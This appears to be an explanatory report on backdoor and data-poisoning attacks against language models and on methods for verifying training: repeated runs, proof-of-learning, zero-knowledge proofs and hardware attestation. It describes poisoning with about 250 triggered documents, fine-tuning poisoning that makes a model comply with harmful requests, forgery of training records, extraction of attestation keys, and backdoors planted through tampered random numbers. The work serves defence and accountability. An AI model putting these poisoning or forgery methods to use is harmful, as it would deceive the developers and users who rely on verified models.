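Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that text an attacker has to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

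Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

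The result has limits, because gibberish is a crude effect and the researchers measured it before the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. In a separate test, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B so that it complied with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

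A developer who signs such a model makes no false statement, but keeping a copy of the training data would help a later investigation. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents, of which 250, roughly one in a million, were poisoned. An investigator would need to read about three million random documents to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. But if users have already discovered the trigger, the investigator can find all 250 by searching the text for it.

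### Extending the record back to training

Supporters of provenance reply that the record does not have to begin when the developer releases the model. It could also support a claim of the form

Train(program, data, random numbers) = W,

where W is the released weights. If anyone edited the weights during or after training, the claim is false. If the data were poisoned, the claim is still true, but others know exactly which data to examine.

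A developer can easily record what data a model was trained on, but Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that the record could be false or incomplete and nobody would know. Researchers have proposed several ways to check such records.

### Repeating the run

The most direct check is to train the model again and compare hashes. This usually fails even when everyone is honest, because different processors round differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give the example

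65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001.

The exact sum is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, but an NVIDIA L40S returns 0. Training involves an enormous number of such sums and uses each result in the next step, so small differences grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of processor produced different models even with the same software and random seed, and with every setting for repeatable results switched on.

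One proposed way to keep the trainer's and auditor's runs from diverging is for both to calculate with extra digits and round after each operation. Suppose they round to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3, and the runs diverge. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same. But copying every direction would cause new mismatches, because if the trainer rounds 3.0001 down to 3, an auditor who rounds 2.9999 down gets 2. The trainer therefore records the direction only when a result is close to halfway between two whole numbers.

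Srivastava and colleagues used this method to exactly reproduce the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, has about fifty times as many weights as that version of GPT-2.

They also adapted a procedure for settling disputes. Both parties save the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes of the saved versions in a tree, as the operator of a signature log does. If the roots differ, the parties work down the tree to the first saved version on which they disagree. With a million saved versions, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the training between that version and the one before it to see who is wrong. A trainer who refuses to hand over a hash fails the audit.

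Hawkeye removes the need to record rounding choices, so the auditor only has to know which type of GPU the trainer used. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs order and round their sums, then wrote a program that reproduces the results on a CPU. The program matched every bit in tests on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. However, matrix multiplication is the main calculation in training but not the only one, and a CPU would be far too slow to repeat a large run.

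Repeating only some of the training steps is a poor way for auditors to catch a small edit. If an insider changes the weights once, between two of 100,000 steps, only one step in the record is wrong. An auditor who repeats 1,000 steps chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

### Proof-of-learning records and their forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a record that a verifier can check without repeating the whole run. The trainer saves the weights at intervals along with the information needed to repeat the training between them. The verifier repeats a few of these segments and accepts small differences. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) judges each difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, roughly

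error = ‖W′ − Wᵢ‖ / ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖,

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded weights before and after the segment, and W′ is what the verifier gets by repeating it.

A small enough edit could probably hide within the tolerance, as Liu and Tsai's targeted edit hid among the rounding differences between quantized files. *Proof-of-Learning* was also designed for a different threat. It defines dishonest forgery as producing a record with less computing than the honest trainer used, which matters when two people both claim to have trained a model. A saboteur who trains the model in full and then adds a backdoor isn't trying to save computing.

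Forgers have even managed to produce training records with little computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presents attacks in which a forger who can modify the training data adjusts the recorded examples until they seem to lead from one set of weights to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also describes records that pass verification although they contain at least one update that honest training could not have produced. This is the more serious failure for someone worried about weight edits, because a planted edit is such an update.

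*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* combines several checks, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's error or its weights, and claims that together they address every attack published at the time. It treats repeating a segment of training as the most reliable test, but says this takes too much compute to do for more than a few segments. The verifier also needs the full training record, which most companies would want to keep secret.

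### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not have to keep the data and weights secret or repeat the training. The trainer publishes hash-like commitments that fix the data and the weights without revealing them, then proves that the training program produces those weights from that data. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

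Producing the proof is extremely slow because every multiplication in training becomes part of the statement to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than running a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. Practical systems for proving training began with logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

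The largest training procedure that *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions being proved step by step is that of VGG-11, an image classifier. Kaizen, the system used, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step. Srivastava and colleagues, citing the same work, give 22 minutes for a step with 16 images. At those speeds, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about three to four years.

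The method that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training for large language models proves a finished model's score on test text, not how anyone trained the model. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses the text, and the trainer proves the score. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test or substitute a better model. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

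This is still a behavioural test, so it misses a backdoor unless the auditor includes the trigger. The proof also applies only to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which could matter if an attacker has prepared the model to behave differently after quantization.

ZkAudit, another system described in the survey, would be more useful for investigating poisoned data. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask for proved answers to further questions, such as how many training documents contain a suspicious phrase, without reading the documents.

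### Attestation and what became of AICert

Secure hardware can certify a training run without anyone repeating it or proving that every multiplication was done correctly. The machine records which program it runs on which data, then signs a statement about the result. Anyone who checks the statement has to trust the hardware and its operators.

AICert, which Mithril Security built with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, works this way. Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, presents it as the solution to the problem that PoisonGPT exposed. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component found in most servers that keeps a running record of hashes. For each new item, the TPM replaces the value in one of its registers:

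new value = H(old value, hash of the item).

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes how the system records the start-up software, then the training inputs, then the finished weights. Nobody can remove an item afterwards without restarting the machine, and changing any item changes the final value. The cloud provider signs the values, and the user compares them with the ones they expect.

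Such a certificate cannot by itself confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use it to do so. They admit later in the same article that the project does not address detecting poisoned models or data, and Mithril's overview says users must check the content of the code and data separately. If ProjectDiscovery had trained its poisoned adapter under AICert, the certificate would still have been accurate. A user could have found the 125 bad examples by reading all 625 training conversations, but nobody can read all the training text of a large model.

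AICert covered only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. H Company, which develops AI agents for businesses, acquired Mithril in May 2025, ten months after the announcement, according to the company database Dealroom. An unnamed source cited by BeBeez said H then concentrated more on automating website tests.

### Physical attacks on secure hardware

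Newer systems use trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data secret even from the machine's own operating system and sign statements about what they run. In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks on these environments. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on machines with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail followed within weeks on newer DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025).

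In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a home-made device between a memory module and its slot to watch the encrypted data passing through. The device cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The processor's encryption always turned the same data into the same coded text, so the researchers could make a dictionary of coded values, recognise those values while the processor was signing, and work out its secret key.

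With Intel's attestation key, researchers could sign false reports for programs that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from another computer. The same attacks would let a developer train with one program and obtain a certificate for another. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

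The attack requires physical access to the machine and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, control of the core of its operating system. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protection. That may be reasonable for a customer who rents a computer from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers, but a developer that trains models in its own data centre has unlimited access to the machines and is the party the certificate is supposed to check. Attested training is therefore more convincing when an independent company runs the hardware.

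Chuang and colleagues did not attack the kind of TPM that AICert used. Whether such an attack is possible hardly matters for AICert, because its design already assumes the cloud provider is honest.

The table compares the methods when they work as intended, along with their main weaknesses.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Cost or largest reported case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
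| Repeating the run | The stated program, data and random numbers give exactly these weights | As much computing as the training; 117 million weights | Few auditors can afford it for a large model |
| Proof-of-learning | The segments checked are approximately right | Repeating some segments and storing many copies of the weights | Published forgeries, and room for small edits |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same as repeating the run, without revealing data or weights | 15 to 22 minutes per step for VGG-11 | Far too slow for large language models |
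| Attestation | A trusted machine reports running this program on this data | Some loss of speed; AICert handled fine-tuning | Anyone with a stolen attestation key can forge the report |

### Where the random numbers came from

A training record that omits the origin of the random numbers can certify a backdoored model, even if it is complete in every other respect. In the white-box constructions in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), the malicious trainer, Snoogle, tampers only with the random numbers.

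Suppose Snoogle gives the bank the program, the data and a file of starting weights. An auditor who repeats the run gets exactly the same model. A zero-knowledge proof that the program turns these inputs into that model is valid, and so is an attestation with the hashes of the program, data and starting weights. Inspecting the starting weights wouldn't reveal tampering either, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honest random numbers if the assumptions behind the indistinguishability proof hold.

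Goldwasser and colleagues propose three remedies:

- The bank chooses the random numbers and gives them to Snoogle as part of the input.
- Snoogle proves that it drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together by a coin-flipping protocol, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple version of the third remedy, each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 wherever the number of ones is odd. For example, the strings 1011, 0110 and 0011 give 1110. Even if only the second server is honest, its random string makes every result equally likely. The commitments stop the last server from choosing its string after seeing the others. A server could still refuse to reveal its string to block a result, so the protocol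 needs a rule for that case.

The random numbers don't all have to go into the record. A program can generate them from a short seed, and the record then needs only the seed, its origin and the generating program. Even a seed that Snoogle chose itself would leave it little freedom, provided that the generator is cryptographically secure. In the version of the backdoor that Collins and colleagues built, an honest hidden unit fits a given key about one time in five. The chance that all 1,200 units fit is

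0.2¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10⁸³⁹,

so Snoogle could not find a suitable seed by trying many. With a weak generator, it might be able to work backwards from the weights it wants. The seed should also determine the order of the training examples and every other random choice in the run.

Goldwasser and colleagues see two drawbacks to verified training. Proving the work takes considerably more computing than doing it, though they hope the technology will improve. More seriously, verification suits a bank that knows exactly which program to run and needs only Snoogle's computers. If the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle chooses the program and the data, and could include poisoned examples. The makers of most open-weight models likewise choose everything, and users see only the result, so even a perfect record would prove only that the developer followed its own instructions.

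### One file and one signer

Even if the model's origin is doubtful, a signature ties the developer to one file, so researchers can still pool their test results. A developer that learns of an investigation can't quietly replace the weights and claim the new ones were there all along. If somebody finds a backdoor, every company can compare hashes to see whether it runs the affected model.

A signature also identifies someone who has to answer questions. An honest developer whose data were poisoned can search its training text for the trigger and check its other models trained on the same text. A dishonest developer can claim that a thief made the signature, but the public log shows when the signature appeared, and people can ask why the developer did not report an entry it now denies making. If the developer has also committed to the weights at each stage of training, a court can demand the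 records and have an expert repeat the disputed step.

How useful a signature is for holding someone responsible depends on who signed. A bank can sue a supplier with an office and a contract. If the signer is a pseudonymous account created last week, users can reject its other models, but its owner can open a new account the same day.
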